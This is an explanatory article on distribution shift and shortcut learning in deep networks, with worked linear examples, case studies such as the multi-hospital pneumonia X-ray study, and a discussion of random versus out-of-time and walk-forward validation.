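# Can deep networks with fixed weights follow changing dependencies among variables?

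## Fixed weights, distribution shift and changing dependencies

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or last week's sales figures, and passes it through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Training starts with random weights and runs the network on examples with known answers. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and the training procedure repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Usually, training stops before developers put the network to use, and the weights stay fixed afterwards.

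The trained weights encode dependencies, which are statistical relations between variables; a correlation is a linear dependency. For example, the weights of a network that forecasts ice-cream sales link hot days to high sales because the two occurred together in the training data. If that relation later weakens or reverses, the weights still encode the old one. Whether this makes the forecasts wrong depends on what exactly changed and on what the network receives besides the current input.

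### How developers train and test a network

Developers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose among variants of the network, which may differ in size or in some other setting that training does not change. They keep the test set for a final measurement. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explains that a third set is needed because the best of many variants tends to have done well partly by chance, which makes its validation score too good. The training score is an even worse guide. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a deep network can be flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, in which case a low training error is no evidence that it will do well on new data.

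What developers want to know is the generalisation error, the expected loss on a fresh example:

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], where (X, Y) comes from P(X, Y)

X is the input, Y the target (the quantity to predict), f the network and L the loss. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and target. Nobody knows P(X, Y), so developers estimate the expected loss by averaging L over the test set. Because the network no longer changes, this is an ordinary estimate of a mean. With 10,000 independent test examples and a loss that counts mistakes, the standard error of the measured error rate is at most half a percentage point.

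That precision depends on the assumption that the examples in all three sets, and those that arrive in use, are drawn independently from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID). This assumption is the reason to expect that weights fitted to old examples will suit new ones, and the reason the test average can be used to estimate the error in use.

A model cannot learn to predict under a new distribution from old data without some restriction on how the two distributions are related. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the distribution of photographs stays the same, but all "cats" become "dogs" and all "dogs" become "cats". Nobody could detect this change from the photographs alone. Real changes are rarely this extreme, but the University of Edinburgh notes call the IID assumption big and usually wrong,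 because the world changes. Evaluation still typically relies on that assumption, according to *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), a paper on how to measure models whose data change over time.

### What can shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the training data and that of the data in use. To see which part has changed, it helps to write the joint distribution as a product, and there are two ways to do so:

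P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) gives the probability of each input, and P(Y|X) the probability of each target once the input is known. The other factoring swaps the roles. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which deals with models of student learning, reads the usual kinds of shift off these factors:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
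- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In winter more people have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as in summer.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. Parliament amends the tax law, and a tax return with the same entries as last year's no longer complies.

Label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well as P(Y). Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough, and 10% of people without it. When 5% of the population has flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. When 30% of the population has flu, that probability rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. People with flu are no more likely to cough than before, but a network that still outputs 30% for a coughing patient is now badly wrong.

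Terminology also varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X, Y). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses the term just as broadly and calls a change in P(Y|X) "class drift". Other authors reserve "concept drift" for changes in P(Y|X) over time, which makes it a form of concept shift. In practice, the different kinds of shift also tend to occur together, as *Drift Happens* (2026) notes. For example, when a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high, the distribution of readings changes, and so does the actual temperature that each reading indicates.

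The type of shift determines what new data a developer needs to correct for it. For covariate shift, Dive into Deep Learning describes a correction that needs new inputs but no new answers. The developer retrains on the old examples and multiplies the loss on each by β(x) = p(x)/q(x), where q is the old input distribution and p the new one. For label shift, the developer can work out the new class frequencies from the network's average outputs on the new inputs and its known pattern of mistakes. These corrections don't work for concept shift. In a severe case, according to the textbook, the developer can do little better than collect new answers and train from scratch. For a slow change, the textbook suggests a few more training steps from the existing weights.

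Covariate shift can do more harm than concept shift, as a small teaching experiment by Solodzhuk, Mao and Lindsay shows in *The problem of changing data distributions*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to predict the price of fruit from the date. The true price followed 0.005x² + 0.1 sin(πx) + 1, with x in weeks from midsummer, which combines a slow annual curve with a fortnightly ripple from deliveries. The network trained only on summer days, and on those it reached an R² of 1.00. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average price, and negative for anything worse.) On autumn days its R² was −9.42, although the price formula had not changed, so this was pure covariate shift. In a second test, the dates were again in summer but deliveries came two days later, so the same dates had different prices. This was pure concept shift, and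 R² fell only to 0.74.

The annual curve accounts for most of the summer variation, and the new delivery day did not change it. Autumn, however, was outside the training range. The correct function was the same there, but the network had no autumn data from which to learn it. Reweighting could not have helped, because q(x) is zero for every autumn day.

### Relations among inputs and relations with the target

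X usually stands for many variables, and P(X) contains all the dependencies among them. Two inputs can become more or less correlated even if the distribution of each one stays the same.

The same change can be a covariate shift for one network and a concept shift for another, depending on which inputs they read. Suppose the ice-cream network reads the temperature and whether schools are on holiday, and both affect sales. In the training years the holidays fell in the hottest weeks, but then the authorities move them to a cooler month. This changes the relation between the two inputs but not the effect of either one on sales. For a network whose weights capture the two effects separately, this is covariate shift, and its forecasts can stay good. For a network that reads only the holiday calendar, holidays predicted high sales partly because they coincided with hot weather. Average sales on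 a holiday are now lower, so P(Y|X) has changed for this network, which is concept shift.

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) describe drift using structural causal models, in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise, X_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i). A drift is a change in one or more parts of this system. If the function that determines an input changes, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes stays the same, but its distribution given a more remote variable may change. If the function that determines the target changes, P(Y|X) changes directly.

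A hidden common cause is a harder case. In the paper's medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery may change too, even though the treatment's effect at each level of severity stays the same. In symbols, P(y|x) can change while P(y|do(x), c) does not, where do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment from outside and c is the severity. An analyst with no record of severity cannot establish from observational data alone that the treatment's effect stayed constant. The choice of remedy therefore depends heavily on the cause of the change, which may be impossible to determine from the data. Whether a given network's predictions suffer is a narrower question, which depends on P(y|x) for the inputs it receives and on whether its training data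 covered the region where new inputs fall.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

A change also has a tempo. In an abrupt change one distribution replaces another almost at once; Webb and colleagues give a stock-market crash as the example. Gradual change is harder to define, and authors differ. For *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, gradual drift means a period in which examples from the old and the new distribution both turn up, and a slight change at every time step goes by the name of incremental drift. Webb and colleagues write the mixed case as

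P_t = (1 − f_t) P_old + f_t P_new

with f_t rising from 0 to 1. Their example of incremental drift is credit-card fraud: as customers receive cards with a new kind of chip, the types of fraud that the chip makes possible become more common, until everybody has the new card.

They also propose measuring drift with a chosen distance D between distributions. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between its start and its end, and the path length is the sum of all the small steps along the way. If a relation changes throughout a year but returns nearly to where it began, the drift has a small magnitude and a long path. Comparing only the first and last months would miss most of the changes that a system had to follow during the year.

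Some regimes recur, such as the seasons, or a phone app that its owner uses one way at home and another at work. Lu and colleagues note that the research aim is then to find the best-matching old regime in the shortest time, whereas with a new regime it is to lose little accuracy and recover quickly.

Recurring change does not always require adaptation. If the month is among the inputs and the relation between temperature, month and sales is the same every year, P(Y|X) never changes, and a network trained on several full years can handle January and July with the same weights. Without the month as an input, the same data show a dependency between temperature and sales that shifts over the year. The harder cases are regimes that no input reveals or that the training data never contained.

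### Four systems that people call a trained network

Whether a deep network can follow a changing dependency depends on which of four arrangements the question refers to. Here w denotes the weights, x the current input, and h whatever the network carries or receives from the recent past.

- f(x; w), a context-free predictor. The weights are fixed and the output depends only on the current input, so the same x gives the same prediction this year and next. Dive into Deep Learning has the example of a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door and never updates.
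- f(x, h; w), a fixed function of the current input and recent history. The weights are just as fixed, but h may contain recent examples, perhaps with their correct answers, or an internal state, meaning activations or memory carried from one step of a sequence to the next. The same x can give different predictions because h differs.
- f(x; w_k), a model that developers retrain at intervals, with k counting the versions. Some do it by the calendar. Others wait for a signal, as in the Drift Detection Method that Lu and colleagues describe: when the error rate reaches a warning level the system starts to build a new model while the old one goes on predicting, and at a higher level it makes the switch.
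- f(x; w_t), a model whose weights change during use. In the version that the University of Edinburgh notes sketch, the system predicts one item at a time and updates the model on each item after predicting it. Other versions do without the correct answers and compute a loss from the incoming inputs alone.

A periodically retrained model is a context-free predictor between retrainings, so it can follow a change only after a delay. On a chart of accuracy, this delay is easy to confuse with a failure to adapt at all. *Tracking Adaptation Time* suggests that the seemingly lasting gap in earlier work between accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data was often a delay in adapting.

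A network with fixed weights w could follow a changing dependency if it computes f(x, h; w), where x is the current input and h is recent history. People who say that a frozen network cannot adapt usually have f(x; w) in mind and tend to overlook this case. Instead of encoding that each extra degree brings ten more sales, the weights could encode a procedure that estimates the effect of a degree from the last thirty days in h and applies it to today. The estimate would then change with the data, even though the procedure is fixed. Whether training produces such procedures, and how well they hold up, is an empirical question.

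Deployed language models, the networks behind chat assistants, are the most familiar example. Such a model can run with the same weights for every user until its developer releases a new version. A user can still paste in a train timetable revised this morning and get an answer based on it, even though that timetable wasn't in the training data. The pasted text serves as h. Researchers call it in-context learning when the text consists of worked examples from which the model picks up a task. Looking up a departure time in a supplied table is much easier than working out from a few noisy observations that a relation between variables has changed.

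## Why a function of the current input fails when dependencies change

A context-free predictor with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. For a linear model, we can work out with a few lines of algebra when a change in dependencies makes that output wrong, and by how much. A deep network without its nonlinear functions is a linear model, so the linear case is a reasonable place to start.

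### The best linear coefficients

Let X be a list of inputs and Y the target, all with mean 0. The model predicts wᵀX, the sum of the inputs after multiplying each by its coefficient. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − wᵀX)²] = Var(Y) − 2wᵀCov(X,Y) + wᵀCov(X,X)w

Cov(X,X) is the table of covariances among the inputs, and Cov(X,Y) lists the covariance of each input with the target. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives Cov(X,X)w = Cov(X,Y). As long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others, the best coefficients are therefore

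w* = Cov(X,X)⁻¹ Cov(X,Y)

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) derive this formula in *Models as Approximations, Part I* without assuming that the data follow a linear model or any other model. The coefficients summarise the joint distribution.

Because Cov(X,X) appears in the formula, a change in the correlations among the inputs looks as if it must move the coefficients. Often it doesn't. Suppose that the target really is linear in the observed inputs, Y = bᵀX + e, with noise e independent of X. Then Cov(X,Y) = Cov(X,X)b, and

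w* = Cov(X,X)⁻¹ Cov(X,X) b = b

The covariances cancel, so b stays the best choice whatever happens to the correlations among the inputs.

The cancellation breaks down when the model lacks one of the causes. If Y = bᵀX + cZ + e and nobody records Z, then

w* = b + c Cov(X,X)⁻¹ Cov(X,Z)

The extra term adds part of Z's effect to the coefficients on the observed inputs. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, but it lowers prediction error as long as the correlation between X and Z lasts. When Cov(X,Z) changes, the best coefficients change too, so fixed coefficients are no longer optimal.

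A badly measured cause has much the same effect as a missing one. Take the ice-cream seller again, and put school holidays and temperature on scales with mean 0 and variance 1. Let each raise sales by one unit per unit, and let r be the correlation between them. The best coefficient on holidays then depends on how good the temperature record is:

| Temperature record | r = 0.8 | r = 0 | r = −0.8 |
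|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With random error of variance 1 | 1.59 | 1 | 0.41 |
| None | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the temperature is recorded exactly, the coefficient stays correct whichever month the holidays are moved to. About three-quarters of the instability remains if the thermometer's errors vary as much as the temperature. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports the same pattern in epidemiology, where error in measuring one cause distorts the coefficient on another, even if the other is measured exactly. The direction of the distortion depends on the sign of the correlation between the two causes.

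The coefficients also change with the distribution of X if the model has the wrong shape. Suppose Y = X² exactly, and fit a straight line. The best slope is 1 if X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 3 if X is spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though P(Y|X) is the same in both cases. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this dependence on the input distribution from straight lines to the best parameters of any functional form that doesn't match the true relation.

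### When a correlation reverses

The damage is easiest to see with a single input. Let X be a proxy for Y, with both at mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation in the training data be 0.8. The formula gives w = 0.8. For any coefficient w and any correlation ρ, the mean squared error is 1 − 2wρ + w². Now let the correlation become −0.8:

| Situation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Correlation 0.8, coefficient 0.8 | 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36 |
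| Correlation −0.8, coefficient still 0.8 | 1 + 1.28 + 0.64 = 2.92 |
| Correlation −0.8, always predicting zero | 1 |
| Correlation −0.8, coefficient refitted to −0.8 | 0.36 |

X carries as much information about Y after the reversal as before, since refitting brings the error back to 0.36. But the old coefficient gives forecasts with nearly three times the error of forecasts that ignore X.

Completing the square gives the general rule. If ρ is the new correlation,

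1 − 2wρ + w² = (1 − ρ²) + (w − ρ)²

Every linear predictor based on X has an error of at least 1 − ρ². Using an outdated coefficient w adds (w − ρ)², which here is 1.6² = 2.56. A proxy can become harmful even if its correlation doesn't change sign. A positive coefficient w does worse than predicting zero as soon as the correlation drops below w/2. In the example this threshold is 0.4, so using the proxy can increase the error even when it is still moderately informative.

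With several inputs, the excess error is (w − w*)ᵀ Cov(X,X) (w − w*), where w* and the covariances come from the new distribution. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) uses this quadratic form for covariate shift and notes that it reduces to the squared distance between w and w* when the new inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

A fixed coefficient still fails when it is trained on data from both regimes. If the correlation is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, the best single value of w is the average correlation, which is 0, and the error is 1. A nonlinear function of X does no better when X and Y are jointly normal in each regime, because at any given x the expected Y is 0.8x half the time and −0.8x the other half, which averages to zero. X has the same distribution throughout, so even a long record of inputs without targets would not reveal the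 reversal.

### What a deep network can do that a linear model cannot

Deep networks often use the rectifier r(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, as the nonlinear function between layers. A network of rectifiers is linear within each region of the input space where the same units are active, but its coefficients differ from region to region. The effective weight on one input can therefore depend on the values of the others.

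This is enough to follow some changes. Add to the reversal example a second input m, which is 1 while the correlation is 0.8 and 0 while it is −0.8. For x between −10 and 10, a network with four hidden units can compute

f(x, m) = 0.8 [r(x − 10(1 − m)) − r(−x − 10(1 − m)) + r(−x − 10m) − r(x − 10m)]

When m = 1, the last two units output zero because their inputs are never positive, while the first two together return x, so the prediction is 0.8x. When m = 0, the two pairs swap roles and the prediction is −0.8x. The error stays at 0.36 through every reversal, even though the weights never change.

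The marker could be the month, a currency code or the general look of an image, and need not be a separate variable, provided that the training data included both regimes and the marker keeps its meaning. Without any marker, the function gives the same prediction for the same x even when the correct predictions differ, and adding layers doesn't change that.

A network can also fail when the correct function hasn't changed, as the one that predicted fruit prices from summer data did in autumn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary testing can miss this failure. To score well on a test set from the training distribution, a network only has to be roughly right on the inputs that make up most of that distribution. On other inputs, its output depends on its architecture and on chance details of its training.

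A change in correlation can push inputs into such a sparse region even when each variable stays within its usual range. Suppose that holidays and temperature each have a true coefficient of 1 and are recorded exactly. If their correlation in training is 0.99, a noisy sample can easily yield a model with coefficient 2 on holidays and 0 on temperature. By the quadratic form above, this model's excess error is 2 − 2r, which is only 0.02 in training but rises to 2 if the correlation falls to zero. The best coefficients are still 1 and 1, as the cancellation requires. The fitted coefficients were already wrong in training, but the training data contained almost no cold holidays to reveal the error.

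### Why training favours shortcuts

When several dependencies fit the training data, a network often learns one that people didn't intend. Researchers call this dependency a shortcut if it may not hold in other data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in those pictures identified shape as the right way to tell them apart.

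The shortcuts a network takes depend on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Convolutional networks take other shortcuts, such as relying heavily on texture, and may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

Some reliance on a correlated cue is optimal for the training distribution, and the omitted-variable term in the formula for w* is an example. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore compared networks with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted only the additional reliance as shortcut bias. They built artificial data with two features that both indicated the class. The core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut feature less often, but they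 made the shortcut more "available", for instance by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing the two into the input. With enough of this amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and adding more layers strengthened it. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, ResNet-18, a standard image network, also favoured the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which cover more pixels than the animal in front of them. Hermann and colleagues also prove that the bias is absent in linear networks and present in rectifier networks, though the proof covers only very wide two-layer networks and depends on several approximations.

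Work on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions, supports a similar conclusion. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify with it as well as possible. In one experiment, images of one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and images of the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles instead made practically no difference, which showed that the networks relied only on the digits.

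The digit was a perfect cue, so the other features were redundant. But Shah and colleagues also built data in which the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature could give 100%, and the networks still used only the simple one. Averaging several networks didn't fix the problem, and neither did training on deliberately perturbed inputs.

The usual classification loss is part of the reason. It produces a correction from each example proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. Training tends to pick up simple features early. Once a simple feature gives confident, correct answers on most examples, the gaps there are small, so the network receives little further correction that could help it learn a harder feature.

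It is less clear how far these results carry over to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous account covers networks with one hidden layer. It is also hard to separate how available a cue is from how well it predicts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available to the network as its correlation with the correct label rose. If that holds generally, networks most readily take up the shortcuts that look most useful in the training data. Some training methods try to discourage this by comparing several environments, but the ordinary training loss has no term for whether a dependency will last.

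### Pneumonia and the hospital in the picture

The best-known medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Reports described signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained convolutional networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, with no patient in both the training and test sets. They used the Indiana images only for external testing of these networks.

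Each network's score was its AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | New patients, same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Most of the large apparent gain in the pooled network's score of 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one source. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, scored 0.861 on the combined test set.

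A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The small metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image gave strong clues, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its hospital.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the sources, which changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. When the two sources had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

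The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could be partly due to chance. The gap of 0.258 between the unbalanced network's internal and external scores is much less likely to be due to chance. Pooling the original data mainly made the internal score a poor guide to external performance. It did not clearly harm performance in Indiana, where the pooled network scored at least as well as the other two. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from the labels, since the labeling method for Mount Sinai counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

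The look of the image served as the marker m in the four-unit network above. The pooled network could use it to apply one base rate to Mount Sinai and another to NIH, which worked well as long as those rates held. At a new hospital, the network has not learned what base rate the look of an image indicates. If the rate at Mount Sinai had fallen, the marker would have misled the network there too.

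Training on a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward group and 32.8% in the emergency group. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored one group of images with black and white inverted.

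### Shortcuts in current large models

The X-ray networks had about 7 million weights each. Today's foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and used for many tasks, are far bigger, but researchers still find similar shortcuts in them.

The closest parallel comes from pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models that turn images of tissue into numerical features for other programs to use. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre that an image came from, partly because centres stain tissue differently. This information also affected classification errors, as programs using the features tended to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 such models, in which robustness rose with the amount of training data but no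 model was fully robust. Standardising the stains and correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in performance.

Medical models that combine images and text can also get a right answer from the wording of the question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One was a language model that received only the question. On 452 questions about findings that were always present, it answered 91.8% correctly, more than the three multimodal systems that made real use of the image, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On another 1,400 questions, where "yes" was right slightly less than half the time, it scored 46.4%. Its weights were the same in both cases, but the dependency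 between a finding being named in the question and being present in the X-ray had changed.

The researchers tested whether the other systems used the image by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's X-ray with the opposite correct answer. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" every time, whatever the image. Four systems did respond to the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their previously correct answers, when every one of those answers should have changed. Some of the unchanged answers probably came from misreading the second X-ray, not from a shortcut. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

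Larger commercial models have shown a milder version of this. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on medical questions chosen to require a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, while guessing would give 20%. It clearly used the picture, but many of its answers also had some other basis, such as which diagnoses are common in questions of this kind. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the picture, mostly because it refused to answer, which was the better behaviour in this situation.

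Text-only models can learn to associate a topic with a sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained the open language model OLMo-2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, with each kind of fact written in its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. When they asked for the same facts in a sentence structure that belonged to another topic, accuracy in the versions trained to follow instructions fell from over 90% to between 40% and 51%. The correct answers stayed the same while the correlation between two parts of the input, topic and sentence structure, changed. By the algebra above, this change should not harm a model that has learned the true relation.

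In the opposite test, Shaib and colleagues kept the familiar structure but replaced key words with their antonyms. The models still produced the original answer at least 90% of the time. Increasing model size from 1 billion to 13 billion weights did not remove the effect. They also found signs of it in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, but they treat those results as speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

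## What held-out validation measures and what it misses

Ordinary testing misses most shortcuts because a random held-out set comes from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the training examples. The usefulness of a held-out score depends on how the developers split the data and what they use the score for.

### What a random held-out set estimates

Suppose the data come from T periods. Let λ_t be the share of examples from period t, and R_t(f) the expected error of a model f in that period. After shuffling, every held-out example is a random draw from the mixture of all the periods, so the expected held-out error is

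λ_1 R_1(f) + λ_2 R_2(f) + … + λ_T R_T(f)

This sum does not include the error in the next period, R_{T+1}(f). The held-out error forecasts it well if the next period resembles the mixture. Otherwise, a larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the mixture, not of R_{T+1}(f).

Suppose the proxy discussed earlier has a correlation of 0.8 with the target for four years and −0.8 in the fifth, with equally many examples from each year. The correlation in the pooled data is (4 × 0.8 − 0.8)/5 = 0.48, so the fitted coefficient is 0.48 and the error on a random held-out set is 1 − 0.48² = 0.77. This average makes the proxy seem worth using, since always predicting zero gives an error of 1, but it combines an error of 0.46 in each of the first four years with 2.00 in the fifth. If the correlation stays at −0.8 in the sixth year, the error will be 2.00, twice the error from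 ignoring the proxy.

Breaking the held-out error down by year would have exposed the problem, and doing so is easy if the examples are dated. This check would not have helped if the reversal had come a year later.

Held-out scores are usually accurate for the distribution the test data come from. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested whether years of tuning against one public test set had inflated scores on SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Miller repeated the original collection process to produce a new test set, and found no evidence that models had overfitted the old one after more than five years of heavy reuse. But on three further test sets with text from outside Wikipedia, scores fell a lot, and by similar amounts across a broad range of models.

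### Random splits, out-of-time tests and walk-forward evaluation

A random split ignores the dates, so each test example has training examples from shortly before and shortly after it. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a dataset that uses the time and the weather to predict how many hire bikes are in use. If the training set contains the counts for nine and eleven o'clock on some morning, a model can get the ten o'clock count nearly right by interpolating. This is impossible in practice, because the eleven o'clock count would not exist yet.

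Random splits can leak in other ways. Another dataset records the same Facebook items at different moments, and a random split spreads these records across the training and test sets. A model that looks up similar training examples exploited this leak to get extremely good scores. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks of some kind in 11 of the 100 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns) they examined. Among the datasets without such problems, 53 may have drifted during collection, but only 15 came with the timestamps needed to check.

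In an out-of-time test, the developer picks a cutoff date, trains and selects the model using only earlier examples, and tests it only on later ones. In the reversal example, a model trained on years one to four has a coefficient of 0.8 and an error of 2.92 on year five. Its error on year six is the same because year six resembles year five. But if the correlation had reversed only in year six, the test on year five would have given a reassuring error of 0.36. The test measures the model's error only under the changes that occurred in the test period, and later changes may be different.

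The cutoff keeps later examples out of training, but later information can still get in. For example, a developer may fill in missing values with averages over the whole record, including the test year. When outcomes take time to appear, a realistic test also needs a gap between the last training example and the cutoff. Somebody who trains a loan model on 31 December doesn't yet know which of December's borrowers will default. If the developer keeps adjusting the model after looking at the test year, that year becomes a validation set.

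Walk-forward evaluation repeats the out-of-time test. The developer trains on the first period and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on:

| Training years | Coefficient | Test year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1–2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 1–3 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 1–4 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.92 |
| 1–5 | 0.48 | 6 | 2.00 |

The average error over the first four tests is 1.00, which is far from the error in any of those years, so it makes sense to report the worst period as well as the mean. Each test period joins the training data at the next step, which is legitimate because its answers would be known by then. Later data leaks into the evaluation when the developer chooses the network's size or learning rate by its average over all the steps, because the "year two" model then has settings chosen with knowledge of year five. To avoid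 this, the developer can choose the settings afresh at each step from earlier data, or leave the last period untouched until the end.

Walk-forward evaluation retrains the model every period, so it doesn't measure how well a network performs when it runs unchanged for five years. That requires a test covering the full five years with no retraining.

### Estimating error and choosing a model

Held-out scores that greatly underestimate future error can still be useful for choosing a model, as long as they rank the models correctly. Suppose the choice in the example is between using the proxy and always predicting zero. The random split favours the proxy, with an error of 0.77 against 1, but in year six the proxy does worse, with an error of 2.00 against 1. A test on year five correctly favours predicting zero.

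However, setting aside the latest year also keeps it out of training. If the developer decides to use the proxy anyway and deploys the model exactly as trained, the order changes:

| Split | Coefficient | Estimated error | Error in year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, years 1–5 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 2.00 |
| Train on years 1–4, hold out year 5 | 0.8 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

Splitting the data at random gives a better model than holding out year five, but a much worse estimate of how well the model will perform. With a linear model, the developer can test on year five to get the better estimate, then refit on all five years to get a better model. This is harder with a deep network, because developers also use the validation set to decide when to stop training, and training on all the data leaves none for this.

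When the future distribution is unknown, no set of examples is obviously the right one for choosing a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore argues that a training method for unfamiliar distributions is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. Its test suite includes three selection criteria for this reason.

### How far scores fall on later data

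Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled five datasets with dates and defined six tasks on them. In their main protocol, networks trained on the years before a cutoff. The researchers held out 10% or 20% of the examples from those same years for one score and used the years after the cutoff for another. The cutoff was 1970 for yearbook portraits, for example, and the end of 2013 for hospital records. These are the results for ordinary training, with the standard deviation over three random seeds in brackets:

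| Task | Held-out, same years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 97.99 (1.40) | 79.50 (6.23) |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.07 (0.15) | 54.07 (0.25) |
| Hospital readmission | 73.00 (2.94) | 61.33 (3.45) |
| Death in hospital | 90.89 (0.59) | 72.89 (8.96) |
| News category from headlines | 79.40 (0.05) | 70.42 (1.15) |
| Research field from paper titles | 53.78 (0.16) | 45.94 (0.97) |

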